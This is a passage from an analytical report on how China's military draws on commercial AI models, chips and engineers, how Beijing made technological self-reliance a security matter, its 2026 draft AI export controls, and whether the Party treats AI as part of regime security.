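Among universities, the PLA relies heavily on the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group with deep ties to the arms industry. The group won 114 contracts, 33 of which went to Northwestern Polytechnical University. Civilian universities also won contracts, including 15 for Shanghai Jiao Tong and seven for Tsinghua, one of which was for software that generates virtual targets for drones. In an Oxford thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) argues that this mixing of military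 and civilian work helped push Washington from restricting particular military buyers towards restricting China as a whole.

The contracts with published prices totaled $535.5 million over two years, a small sum next to the several hundred billion dollars China spends on its military each year. The true total is almost certainly higher, because McFaul and colleagues could not see classified purchases.

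### Commercial models in PLA tenders

The PLA's most direct link to China's leading AI companies is through their language models. McFaul and Bresnick write in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that, as far as they know, commercial laboratories rather than the government build the country's best models. In March 2025 a PLA unit in Anhui asked for a cyber range, a network for practising attacks and defence, that could work with DeepSeek's models. In August 2025 another unit wanted DeepSeek to translate, write documents and analyse flight paths. Other requests covered propaganda and the control of groups of unmanned vehicles.

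The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (October 2025) found dozens of procurement documents in six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek, and found that private firms had won most of the contracts. The PLA's procurement platform posts about 25,000 notices a day, so these documents are a tiny share of the total. Reuters' *DeepSeek Powers China's Military Drones, Robot Dogs* reports a dozen tenders from 2025 that indicated use of DeepSeek, but Reuters could not verify every tender that Jamestown had seen.

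Two committees of the US House of Representatives gave more examples on 20 November 2026, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). They traced military interest in commercial models back to an October 2024 request to run models from Zhipu, a Beijing company, on an office network. They also reported that people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and Zhipu, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

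There are reasons to be cautious about the committees' evidence. They cite a July notice for a cyber range that would support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick quote the same two phrases from the Anhui notice, so the examples may overlap. The committees identified no live operation that used DeepSeek. Their Republican chairmen also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) opens its report by comparing those models to equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms firm.

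Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied the largest collection of requests, comprising more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Budgets were mostly small, many deadlines were only three to six months away, and none of the requests was for a major weapons system, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting. The requests show what people in the PLA wanted, but Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether suppliers delivered anything that worked or whether units used it.

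### Chips

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that at least seven Chinese universities that support the armed forces had sought access to the H200, the most powerful AI chip that Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell in China. Two of them, Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical, belong to the Seven Sons and wanted to rent the chips' computing power. Bloomberg relied on procurement records and found no proof that any of the seven had gained access, and no sign of lawbreaking. Many of the requests were for a single server with eight chips. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, said such a server was far too small to train a leading model but could adapt an existing one for autonomous weapons or cyber operations.

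Nvidia replied that it would be "silly" to think the Chinese military would rely on a few dozen second-hand chips, and that China had millions of domestic chips to spare. Nvidia has an interest in saying this because it wants to keep selling in China, but the known quantities are indeed small. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, found that Chinese universities and research institutes, most of them tied to the government and defence industry, bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026.

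Some purchases were much bigger. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a cluster of 474 linked computers that the National University of Defense Technology ordered for about $55 million, equal to roughly a tenth of the total value of the priced contracts in CSET's two-year sample. WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese companies, examined more than 3,800 procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Nvidia's A100, which Washington barred from China in October 2022, appeared in 177 of them. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) notes that the records do not document final delivery, so the title of WireScreen's announcement goes further than its evidence.

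An embargo would do the PLA little harm in the first months, because the chips it already has would keep working. Many PLA requests also specify domestic technology, and the firm that won some of the largest DeepSeek contracts builds mainly on Huawei processors. Sabotage or strikes against commercial data centres would do harm sooner, because the PLA also rents computing capacity. Its Joint Logistics Support Force, for instance, agreed to buy about $2.8 million of computing time from Paratera, a commercial provider.

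Even then, Beijing could redirect any surviving computing capacity from civilian users to the PLA. If military demand is as modest as it appears from the public contracts, a small remnant of China's computing power might be enough. Nobody outside China can be sure, and McFaul and Bresnick concede that they can't measure from their records how much American hardware the PLA uses.

The loss would grow over several years, because chips fail and become obsolete, and retraining systems throughout a war would take far more chips than the PLA seems to use today. The outcome would depend mostly on whether Huawei could still supply chips. If the crippling effort stopped only Nvidia's sales, the PLA would have slower replacements, but if it also stopped Chinese chipmaking, the PLA would have to rely on a shrinking stock.

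### Frontier models

Remler's assessment for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is the most detailed public attempt to judge what Chinese models could do for the PLA. It relies on public benchmarks, technical documents and reported uses. Remler finds the models most useful for analysis before and after a strike, such as combining intelligence, ranking targets, tracking supplies and assessing damage. At the time, leading Chinese models solved about half the problems on SWE-Bench Pro, a hard test of software engineering, while the American models Remler compared them with solved more than 55 per cent. Remler calls this good enough for selective adoption but "immature for wider use".

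The benchmark scores date from early 2026 and are now a weaker guide to Chinese models. Remler's other reasons are less dated. A missile flies too fast to wait for an answer from a distant data centre, and it can't carry the hardware or power supply for a large model. Jamming and damaged sensors cause errors in AI systems, and old military software makes these systems hard to install. Remler expects engineers to overcome much of this, partly by shrinking large models into small ones.

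Remler previously led AI policy in a State Department technology office and argues that the best policies "degrade China's overall capacity to develop and use AI". That aim gives Remler strong reason to stress how much the PLA already gains from Chinese AI, so the judgement of immaturity is more credible.

The PLA would keep its copies of Chinese AI models even if the country's laboratories stopped work, and no foreign government could recall them. DeepSeek, Alibaba and others publish the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of many of their models, and anyone with a copy can run it without the developer's help. The PLA has explored running several of these models on isolated internal networks, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026).

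Running a model also takes far less hardware than training one. The Chinese company DataExa sells a military language model called Tianji with up to about 130 billion weights. chinatechnosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* reports that the largest version appears to need six Huawei chips with 64 gigabytes of memory each. This is plausible, since the model takes up 260 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and the six chips hold 384.

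Training a large model takes far more computation than running one. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training text. Training a 130-billion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations. If each chip managed 100 trillion operations a second, the same six chips would need roughly 400 years. An effort to cripple China's AI could therefore stop it from training new large models and still leave the PLA able to use old ones.

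Weapons would be affected least, since many run small specialised systems. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) suggested that the PLA might put AI directly on its platforms to make up for vulnerable networks. Military researchers also make small models by distillation, training them on a larger model's answers. *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) summarises a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that researchers had used American models in this way. The PLA therefore has a source of good models besides the Chinese laboratories, though distillation still requires chips and access to an American model.

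Over years, a frozen model would become less useful as other countries' models improved. Cyber operations would probably suffer first, because defenders with better models would be fixing the flaws that an old model could still find. Remler also points to the American strikes on Iran in 2026, in which Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped target more than 1,000 sites in 24 hours. A PLA that stayed at the level of 2026 might face an opponent that planned much faster and had several more years of practice.

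### Engineers

There is less evidence on people, because CSET counts contracts and does not track researchers' careers. Remler writes that economic growth, military modernisation and surveillance in China all draw on the same supply of AI research, talent and computing power. The university contracts support this to some extent, because when Tsinghua builds software for the PLA, its researchers use skills they probably gained largely on civilian projects.

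Those skills would survive an embargo or the destruction of a data centre. The PLA might even gain in the first months, if engineers with no commercial work moved to state laboratories. The damage would come later, because people learn to train large models by training them, and a generation without large clusters would learn less. Some of the best engineers would also go abroad, if Beijing let them. This loss would be the slowest and the hardest to estimate, and might be the hardest to reverse.

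### The case that fusion works badly

All this assumes that civilian technology reaches soldiers in a usable form, and often it may not. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that state conglomerates are still protected from competition for major weapons. Many PLA requests require bidders to have operated for at least three years, which excludes the newest companies. The PLA can still get a young company's model through an older contractor, as it has with DeepSeek, but it then depends on the contractor to adapt the model well.

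PLA specialists also have doubts. The Jamestown Foundation cites experts at the army's artillery and air defence academy who consider DeepSeek's R1 too large for small autonomous platforms. Evaluators at defence research institutes found that response times fluctuated, that results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress, and that tests had used too few samples. Zhang Xicheng has similarly complained in *PLA Daily* about units where data does not flow.

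These failings make the PLA less dangerous, but also less vulnerable to an effort to cripple China's AI industry, since it can't lose technology it has not yet adopted. But Probasco and colleagues point out that China's defence conglomerates have historically struggled to develop this technology themselves. The PLA therefore has no strong alternative to the civilian sector if it wants to improve.

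### How much capability would a crippling effort remove?

If the PLA lost access to China's civilian AI industry, the effect in the first few months would probably be very small. Its missiles, ships and aircraft would work much as before, and so would most of the small AI systems on board. The losses would be in rented computing, cyber tools, staff work and a large number of experiments. After several years, the PLA could lose much of the improvement it hopes to get from AI. That might be decisive if its theorists are right about intelligentized warfare, but tolerable if they have exaggerated its importance.

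CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* quotes Bresnick, who argues for tighter chip controls, as saying that the range of technologies the PLA buys shows America's "limited ability to really hammer or constrain China's military modernization". The two positions are compatible, since controls can slow the PLA's work on language models without affecting its drones or sonar.

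The short-term estimate is more reliable than the long-term one, but secret programmes could make both wrong. These programmes might rely on defence institutes that would barely be affected by harm to commercial companies, or they might depend on those companies more than public tenders show. In January 2026 the PLA sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. If such a system is now widely used and needs regular updates from the companies, harm to them would affect the PLA more in the first months than the public record suggests.

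## How did technological self-reliance become a matter of national security?

The Party taught that foreign suppliers could cut off vital technology long before AI chips became a concern, but its remedy has changed over the decades. In the 2000s, Chinese planners expected to learn core technology by trading with the countries that had it. By 2021, the leadership had come to see dependence on that trade as a danger in itself, and it wrote technology into the national security strategy.

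### The century of defeats and the Soviet withdrawal

Official Chinese history treats the period from the start of the First Opium War in 1839 to the Communist victory in 1949 as a century of humiliation by better-armed foreigners. Schoolchildren learn this lesson as a saying, "the backward will be beaten". The notes to the Center for Strategic Translation's *Safeguard Technological Security* (2025), an English edition of a Party text, trace much of the leadership's interest in new technology to this view of history. Chinese leaders often blame the country's decline on its failure to industrialise, and they know that the dominant powers of the last three centuries were also the leading innovators.

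The history does not fit the saying neatly. When Japan destroyed China's northern fleet in 1894–95, the two largest Chinese ships were German-built ironclads, heavier than any Japanese ship. China had bought the technology and still lost, largely because of poor training, supply and command. A Party historian could reply that bought weapons are no substitute for an industry that can build and maintain them, and the Party now holds a similar view about chips.

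In the 1950s engineers from the Soviet Union, then China's ally, helped China build much of its heavy industry and begin a nuclear programme. In the summer of 1960, as the two Communist parties quarrelled, Moscow recalled about 1,400 experts within weeks and cancelled hundreds of contracts and projects. Chinese scientists carried on alone and tested an atomic bomb in October 1964. The Party concluded that foreign help lasts only as long as good political relations, and that a poor country can make a strategic technology by itself if the state puts enough people and money into it.

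### Learning through trade

Economic reform made dependence on other countries look less dangerous. In 1987 Wang Jian, an economist at the State Planning Commission, proposed that China import materials, use its cheap labour to make simple goods for export, and spend the earnings on new machinery for its ageing heavy industry. Zhao Ziyang, then the Party's general secretary, endorsed the idea, and later leaders continued to open the economy. They believed the first two decades of the twenty-first century would be a "period of strategic opportunity", when China could safely use foreign money and know-how.

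The State Council's science plan of 2006 belongs to that period, but it already stated that "real core technologies cannot be bought" in fields vital to the economy and national security. The planners wanted China to become self-sufficient in many fields, from renewable energy to protein research. But as the Center for Strategic Translation explains, they expected Chinese firms to get there by joining the world economy. Firms could learn to make core technologies by working with, supplying and competing against the companies that had them.

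In 2016 the State Council published a more ambitious innovation strategy, in which it admitted that "certain key core technologies are under others' control". The 2025 white paper on national security repeated this admission, but only in its Chinese version. Under the strategy, China was to have a working national innovation system by 2020, reach a leading position in world science and technology by 2030, and become a strong technological power by 2050. The fields listed for a national effort included high-end general-purpose chips by 2020, and robotics and "intelligent manufacturing" by 2030. AI did not yet have its own entry. The Center's notes describe the motive as still mainly economic, a fear that hostile foreigners could hold China's growth hostage.

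### ZTE and Huawei

In April 2018 the US Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, because it had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American chips and software, and within a month it had stopped its main operations. President Trump let it reopen that summer, after it agreed to pay a $1 billion fine and replace its board. In May 2019 Washington restricted sales to Huawei, a much larger company, and in 2020 it extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools.

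The ZTE case showed Beijing that one order from a foreign government department could close a major Chinese company. This mattered more to Beijing than the legal merits of the case, which Washington could describe as law enforcement. On 28 May 2018, six weeks after the ban, Xi told an assembly of China's leading scientists that nobody could obtain key core technologies by asking, buying or begging. Chinese planners had said much the same about buying in 2006, but they had not yet seen a government block sales to a customer that was willing to pay.

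Party policy then changed quickly. In April 2020 Xi called for an economy that relied mainly on domestic supply and demand, with foreign trade as a supplement. That October he told the Politburo that "security is a prerequisite for development". In November 2021 the Politburo reviewed a national security strategy for 2021–25 that included technology security among its key areas. Shen's *US-China tech war* reports that the leadership never published the full text, so outsiders know of the decision only from Xinhua's summary. According to that summary, the Politburo wanted supply chains that could withstand shocks, and better governance of AI security, biosecurity and data. The strategy treated AI as something the state had to control, at a time when the leadership already wanted to protect technology in general from foreigners.

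### The reasoning in the 2022 study outline

In April 2022 the office of the Central National Security Commission, a Party body that Xi chairs, published a study outline that teaches officials how to think about security. It is a handbook and gives no orders, but it consists largely of Xi's own ideas and carries far more authority than an officer's essay or a scholar's article. Its seventh chapter has a section on technology, which appeared six months before Washington's first broad controls on AI chips. The argument is scattered among exhortations about talent and research funding, but it can be set out in order:

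1. Technological strength decides the balance of power between states. Backwardness was one of the roots of China's past defeats.
2. Countries that own key core technologies treat them as treasures and will not hand them over, so China cannot buy them or beg for them.
3. A country without them therefore has its economy and its defence at the mercy of others.
4. China still lacks several of them, including high-end chips, industrial software, crop seeds and scientific instruments.
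5. China's political system can concentrate resources on great tasks, and has produced major technologies that way before.
6. The state must therefore organise the whole country to make these technologies at home, and must treat the work as a matter of national security.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which is false as a general claim. Foreign companies sold China advanced chips for decades and would have sold more. But the argument needs only the weaker premise that a foreign government might one day stop the sales, and the US restrictions on ZTE and Huawei were good evidence for that.

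The weaker premise is also very hard to refute. An embargo confirms it, and an offer to sell doesn't disprove it, because the seller could later withdraw the offer. Beijing reasoned this way after Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip in China. AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) reports that by then the Chinese government was encouraging companies to use domestic chips. American concessions on chips are therefore unlikely to persuade Beijing to abandon self-reliance, though they might affect how fast and at what cost it pursues it.

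The fifth premise is weaker than the Party admits. The "new whole-of-nation system" that the drafters want descends from the bomb programme. The state would still organise the work, but the market would now play what they call the "decisive role" in allocating resources. The bomb programme had a fixed goal that other countries had already reached, whereas the best chips improve every year, so a state that concentrates on today's chip may succeed and still be behind. China did not meet the 2016 strategy's ambition for high-end chips on time. Economists whose work the Center summarises also found that the money mostly goes to sectors where Chinese firms are already competitive or could soon become so. That may be a sensible way to overtake rivals, but it doesn't follow the handbook's advice to address the most urgent gaps first.

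The Chinese text is franker about China's weaknesses than the English translation. It says the country's capacity for original innovation is still not strong. The translation says innovation capabilities "began at a very weak starting point", which moves the weakness into the past.

#### Assassin's maces

In one passage, the document goes beyond self-sufficiency and tells officials to develop unique "assassin's maces" so that an enemy cannot carry out a technological surprise attack. The term comes from folklore, and Chinese strategists use it for a weapon or technique that lets the weaker side disable a stronger one. The document adds that without a few of these China will remain at the mercy of others, and it quotes Xi's call for an "asymmetric" strategy that exploits China's own strengths.

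The section mentions an enemy only here, and the aim changes as a result. Making its own chips helps a country survive an embargo, but a mace would let it hurt whoever imposes one. The section gives no examples, so a mace could be a weapon or an export that other countries cannot replace. Either way, by 2022 officials were learning to connect technology policy with deterrence.

#### Against closing the door

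The same drafters insist that China must not innovate "behind closed doors". They write that the more foreigners blockade and suppress the country, the more it must avoid isolating itself, and that it should join global research networks more actively. This is consistent with the rest of the argument if openness is a way to learn from other countries and self-reliance is a safeguard for when that is no longer possible. The Center borrows the phrase "hedged integration" for the wider economic policy, which is meant to make China both harder to cut off and more central to world trade.

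In practice the two aims often conflict. A government that tells its companies to avoid Nvidia gives up some openness, and probably some speed, to reduce the risk of depending on a foreign supplier. The handbook has no rule for how much to give up.

#### Which kind of security?

The drafters write that core technologies in Chinese hands will guarantee economic security, national defence "and security in other areas". They do not name political security, but the "other areas" could well include it, because Xi's holistic approach treats all the domains of security as connected. The drafters also warn that a country without an advantage in core technology has no political strength, though here they mean its standing among other states. On this text alone, a foreign attempt to deny China technology is an attack on its economy and defence, and a reader would have to infer that it is also an attack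 on the Party.

AI is also less prominent in the section than a reader in 2026 might expect. Chips are among the technologies that foreigners could cut off, but AI is not listed there. The drafters put it first in a list of frontier fields where China should seize the lead, and again in a list of technologies that need new laws because they could do harm.

### Xi brings the argument to AI

China had wanted to lead in AI since 2017, when the State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader by 2030. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes heavy investment and few rules in the early years. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the first American chip controls, ended official confidence. Singer and Sheehan write that the controls then seemed a major, perhaps even existential, risk to Chinese AI development. Their effect proved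 modest, because Chinese firms had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. The success of DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025 restored much of the confidence.

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its first study session on AI since October 2018. Xi called AI a strategic technology that was leading a new industrial revolution. Applying the study outline's formulas to AI, he said China should use the new whole-of-nation system, concentrate its efforts on high-end chips and basic software, and build AI hardware and software that it could control itself. He also admitted to "shortcomings and weaknesses in basic theories and key core technologies". That admission appears in the Chinese report and in CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, but is missing, perhaps by oversight, from CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the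 CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

Much of the session was about growth. Xi praised China's data, factories and huge market, asked for government purchasing and tax policy to support AI, and wanted schools to teach it at every level. The only dangers he raised were those of the technology itself, and he called for monitoring, early warning and emergency plans to deal with them. Xinhua's report does not mention the United States, the armed forces or national security. Such reports are edited summaries, so Xi may have been blunter in the session itself. Still, the leadership chose to present AI self-reliance to the public as a way to win an industrial race.

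The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature adopted in March 2026, turned technological self-reliance into a programme for the years to 2030. In its proposals for the plan, published in October 2025, the Central Committee had called for extraordinary measures to achieve decisive breakthroughs in several fields, including integrated circuits and basic software. It also wanted AI to be used throughout the economy. If China follows both instructions, it will depend much more on computing power by 2030 than it does now, so losing that power would do more damage, even if more of the chips are Chinese.

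### Guarding what China has

As well as reducing its reliance on foreign technology, Beijing has moved to restrict exports of its own. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that Chinese companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI, and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power. The public had until 15 November to comment. Exporters of the listed technologies had to register immediately, even for deals already under way, and this requirement lasts until the final catalogue takes effect.

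The draft bans the export of models trained on the state's most sensitive data, and of high-performance agents for defence, core government work and critical infrastructure. Rong Zhihui (2026) explains in *No Getting Away, China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, published in a Guangzhou magazine, that a broader rule restricts other large models that meet any one of three technical tests: training took at least 10²⁶ operations, the model has at least 2 trillion parameters (weights), or it ranks in the world's top ten. Technology already in the public domain is exempt, which matters a great deal for Chinese models because developers publish so many of them.

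| Model | Test it meets | Published weights? | Likely effect of the draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | Size | Yes | Open version exempt |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Size | Yes | Open version exempt |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Top-ten rank (1.6 trillion parameters, below the size limit) | Yes | Exempt |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Size | No | Restricted |

The size test can cover a model that falls below the computing limit. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a 2-trillion-parameter model that used all its parameters would reach the limit of 10²⁶ operations after about 8.3 trillion tokens. But many very large models use only a small share of their parameters for each token. If such a model used 50 billion parameters per token and trained on 30 trillion tokens, it would need 9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the limit.

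The commerce ministry's spokesperson gave safety as the main reason for the AI controls, saying that software that writes and mutates malicious code could help terrorists or other hostile groups attack power grids or government systems, and that the state wanted to keep AI under human control. The spokesperson called the revision routine and denied that it targeted any country. Safety explains the proposed ban on AI that writes malware better than it explains the top-ten test, because a model's rank measures its competitive value at least as much as its danger. The spokesperson also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, which would make sense if the aim were to protect a lead.

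Chinese commentators were more open about this. In *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), analysts told the Party-owned Global Times that China used to depend on imported technology, now also exports it, and has to stop its core technologies from leaking out. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, complained that some countries restrict Chinese research while forcing Chinese companies to hand over technology, and said the catalogue would stop them from "cherry-picking" the best of it.

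Rong traces the policy partly to Manus, a Chinese start-up whose AI agent drew wide attention in the spring of 2025. The company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer, and in December Meta announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026 the state's investment-review office prohibited the purchase, and in August Manus declared itself independent again. Beijing had found that a company could take Chinese technology abroad simply by moving. The new registration rule covers any deal that gives a foreigner control of the technology's owner.

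China was already guarding some of its technology before 2026, so that year did not mark a clean shift from catching up to protection. The catalogue has existed since 2001, and the ministry added recommendation algorithms to it in August 2020, while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok. The 2022 study outline included instructions for officials to manage transfers of sensitive intellectual property to foreigners. Another explanation for the timing comes from Singer and Sheehan, who argue that the Party loosens control over technology when it feels behind and tightens it when it feels strong. The draft fits that pattern, although they wrote a year before it appeared.

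The controls are also looser than the headlines suggested. Foreigners can still use Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces, and companies that want to publish a restricted model's weights would get an automatic licence. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). But because companies still need a licence, the ministry will know in advance what each one plans to release, and it could later refuse permission.

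Automatic licences would also cover Chinese firms that send chip designs to foreign factories for manufacture. Beijing is making sure that its companies can still have chips made abroad even as it guards its AI.

### How self-sufficient is China at the end of 2026?

China is close to self-sufficient in AI models, but not in hardware. Its companies design and train their own models, several of which rank among the best in the world. Chinese researchers have trained some systems on the answers of American models, but the companies could continue without this help.

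China's progress in chips looks dramatic in the sales figures. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told AP that the company had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the export controls. In 2025 Nvidia had 55 per cent of the Chinese market for AI servers and Chinese suppliers had 41 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware. By July 2026 the domestic share had passed half (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*).

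Estimates of Nvidia's remaining share of the Chinese market vary widely. Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) bases those shares on figures from the research firm IDC for the first half of the year. Park's *The Great Decoupling* cites a projection by the brokerage Bernstein that gives Nvidia about 8 per cent of the market in 2026 and Huawei about half. A forecast and a count can differ for many reasons, but both show Nvidia losing ground.

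Market share is a poor measure of self-sufficiency, though. When imports stop, domestic firms can take a larger share of a market that has too few chips, and a Chinese-branded chip may contain foreign memory or have been made on foreign machines. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* finds that Chinese access to advanced chipmaking, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging remains severely constrained and the gap between demand and supply is widening. Without enough high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data, Huawei cannot finish the processors it designs.

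The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and that growing Chinese production will reduce this to 11 times in 2028. By then, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will have risen from nearly three times to nine. Multiplying the 2028 ratios gives 99, so Huawei would produce about 1 per cent of Nvidia's computing power that year. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, makes deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's production and puts the figure at 4 per cent for 2026 and 2 per cent for 2027. The Council uses its figures to argue for keeping export controls, but Epoch AI's estimates put Huawei even further behind.

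Both compare one Chinese company with a firm that supplies most of the world, so they understate China's total computing supply. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that supply at the equivalent of 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Epoch AI's worldwide total is about 20 million, which would give China roughly 14 per cent. Most of China's supply is domestic chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Legal imports and smuggling account for much of the rest. Foreign governments could cut off the rented capacity without acting inside China.

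An embargo on finished chips would therefore do less damage now than in 2022, though controls on memory, chipmaking machines and rented computing could still do serious harm. As domestic production grows, all of these measures will become less effective. A foreign government that wanted to cripple Chinese AI would increasingly have to disable factories and data centres on Chinese soil, which would look much more like an act of war than trade restrictions do.

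## Does the Party count AI as part of its own hold on power?

If a foreign power attacked Chinese data centres, the Party's leaders might see it as an attack on their rule as well as on China. That depends partly on what they think keeps them in power. Their fullest public statement on the subject is the national security white paper that the State Council Information Office released on 12 May 2025. Its passages on protecting Party rule don't mention AI or chips, but they tell officials to stop trouble in any field from becoming political trouble, an instruction that could apply to the loss of AI.

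### The holistic approach to national security

Xi set out the "holistic approach to national security" on 15 April 2014, at the first meeting of the Central National Security Commission. It treats security as one problem with many connected parts, so a food shortage, a bank failure and a border clash all fall under the same Party body. Xi's original list had eleven parts, and the one in the white paper has twenty. AI, data, cyberspace, and science and technology each have their own entry. The other sixteen are politics, the armed forces, territory, the economy, finance, culture, society, food, raw materials, ecosystems, biology, nuclear matters, Chinese interests abroad, space, the deep sea and the polar regions.

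Because AI is listed separately there, officials have to plan for its risks, but the listing is weak evidence of how much the Party depends on it. The list also includes the polar regions, and losing China's Antarctic stations would not bring down the Party.

The drafters rank the domains of security, making the people's safety the purpose of the approach, political security its root (*genben*) and economic security its base. Military, technological, cultural and social security are safeguards (*baozhang*), and international security is a support. As a technology, AI falls under the safeguards, which matter because of what they protect, so it is one of the things that help to keep the Party safe. The official English translation calls the approach "dependent on" the four safeguards, which makes technology sound more fundamental than it does in Chinese.

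The ranking is older than the white paper. China's legislature included an earlier version in the National Security Law of July 2015, available in English as DigiChina's *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015).

| | 2015 law | 2025 white paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the state must protect | Regime, sovereignty, unity and territorial integrity, the people's welfare, sustained economic and social development, other major interests | Nearly the same list, now under the name "core interests" |
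| Root | Political security | Political security |
| Safeguards | Military, cultural and social security | Military, technological, cultural and social security |
| Policy on technology | Domestic control of strategic and core technologies | Breakthroughs in chips and industrial software, early investment in AI |
| AI | Not among the security tasks | A domain of its own |

The Party had added technology to the safeguards by its 20th Congress in October 2022, the month Washington imposed its first broad controls on AI chips. The controls probably didn't cause the change, since the study outline for officials had already given technology its own section that April. Between 2015 and 2025, technology rose to the same rank as the army and culture, but political security stayed above all three.

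Chen Yixin, who runs the Ministry of State Security, also treats technology as a means to security. His *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook* lists greater technological self-reliance and better defences against sanctions among the ways to improve national security. His ministry hunts spies and subversives, so technology policy now concerns the people most directly responsible for guarding the regime.

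### Political security and core interests

The drafters define political security as the security of political power and the political system, and later add the security of ideology. They write that its most fundamental part is upholding the Party's leadership and ruling position and the socialist system. They call political security the "lifeline" of national security and warn that without it China would fall apart and lose any hope of national rejuvenation.

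According to The Tribune's *China's new national security, White paper reveals paranoia*, Mathieu Duchâtel of the Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, regards the elevation of political security to a "lifeline" as one of the white paper's four key concepts. "Lifeline" may be a stronger word than before, but political security already ranked as the foundation in 2015.

The drafters describe threats to political security in terms of people and ideas. They list Western talk of "universal values", colour revolutions, street politics, and separatism in Tibet and Xinjiang, and they count the restoration of order in Hong Kong as a success. The only technology they mention in this part is the internet, which they want to keep "healthy and clean". Chips and AI come up later, under high-quality development, near grain, energy and the housing market. There the drafters call for breakthroughs in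 "chokehold" technologies, which foreigners could use to cripple Chinese industry.

This division between foreign pressure on development and political danger at home goes back at least to November 2013, when Xi explained why China needed a security commission. He said China had to protect its sovereignty, security and development interests abroad, and political security and social stability at home. University officials still learn this passage, which appears near the front of a study reader that Lanzhou University's Party propaganda department compiled in April 2025. The division has never been strict, since the Party also blames foreigners for stirring up dissent at home, but a chip embargo fits more naturally among the foreign threats to development.

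#### Two core interests that an attack on AI could touch

The core interests listed in the white paper are mainly political power, sovereignty, unity and territorial integrity, the people's wellbeing, and sustainable economic and social development. This list is more abstract than the usual foreign shorthand of Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang, which all fall under unity and territorial integrity.

The Chinese term for political power is *guojia zhengquan*, and *zhengquan* is also the first element in the definition of political security. In the same article of the 2015 law, DigiChina translates the term as "national regime" and the Hong Kong government translates it as "state power". The official English version of the white paper also uses "state power". Someone who compared only the English versions might conclude that Beijing had switched from talking about the regime to talking about the state,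 although the Chinese hasn't changed.

Regime security and economic development are therefore both core interests. An effort to cripple Chinese AI could harm a core interest by damaging the economy, even if nobody in Beijing thought Party rule was in danger. Evidence that AI matters to China's core interests is therefore not enough to show that it matters to the Party's survival.

Calling something a core interest also doesn't show how hard Beijing would fight for it. In 2015 China used nearly the same list to define national security as a whole. If almost everything that counts as national security is also a core interest, the term no longer identifies the few things China would go to war over.

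The same separation appears in the "four red lines" that the paper sets for the United States: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and system, and its right to development. The paper accuses unnamed countries of waging technology wars against China and promises a "resolute and strong counteraction" to any attempt to undermine the right to development. This serious threat covers American technology controls better than anything in the paper's account of political security. But the political system is a separate red line, and the paper doesn't say that an attack on development also crosses it.

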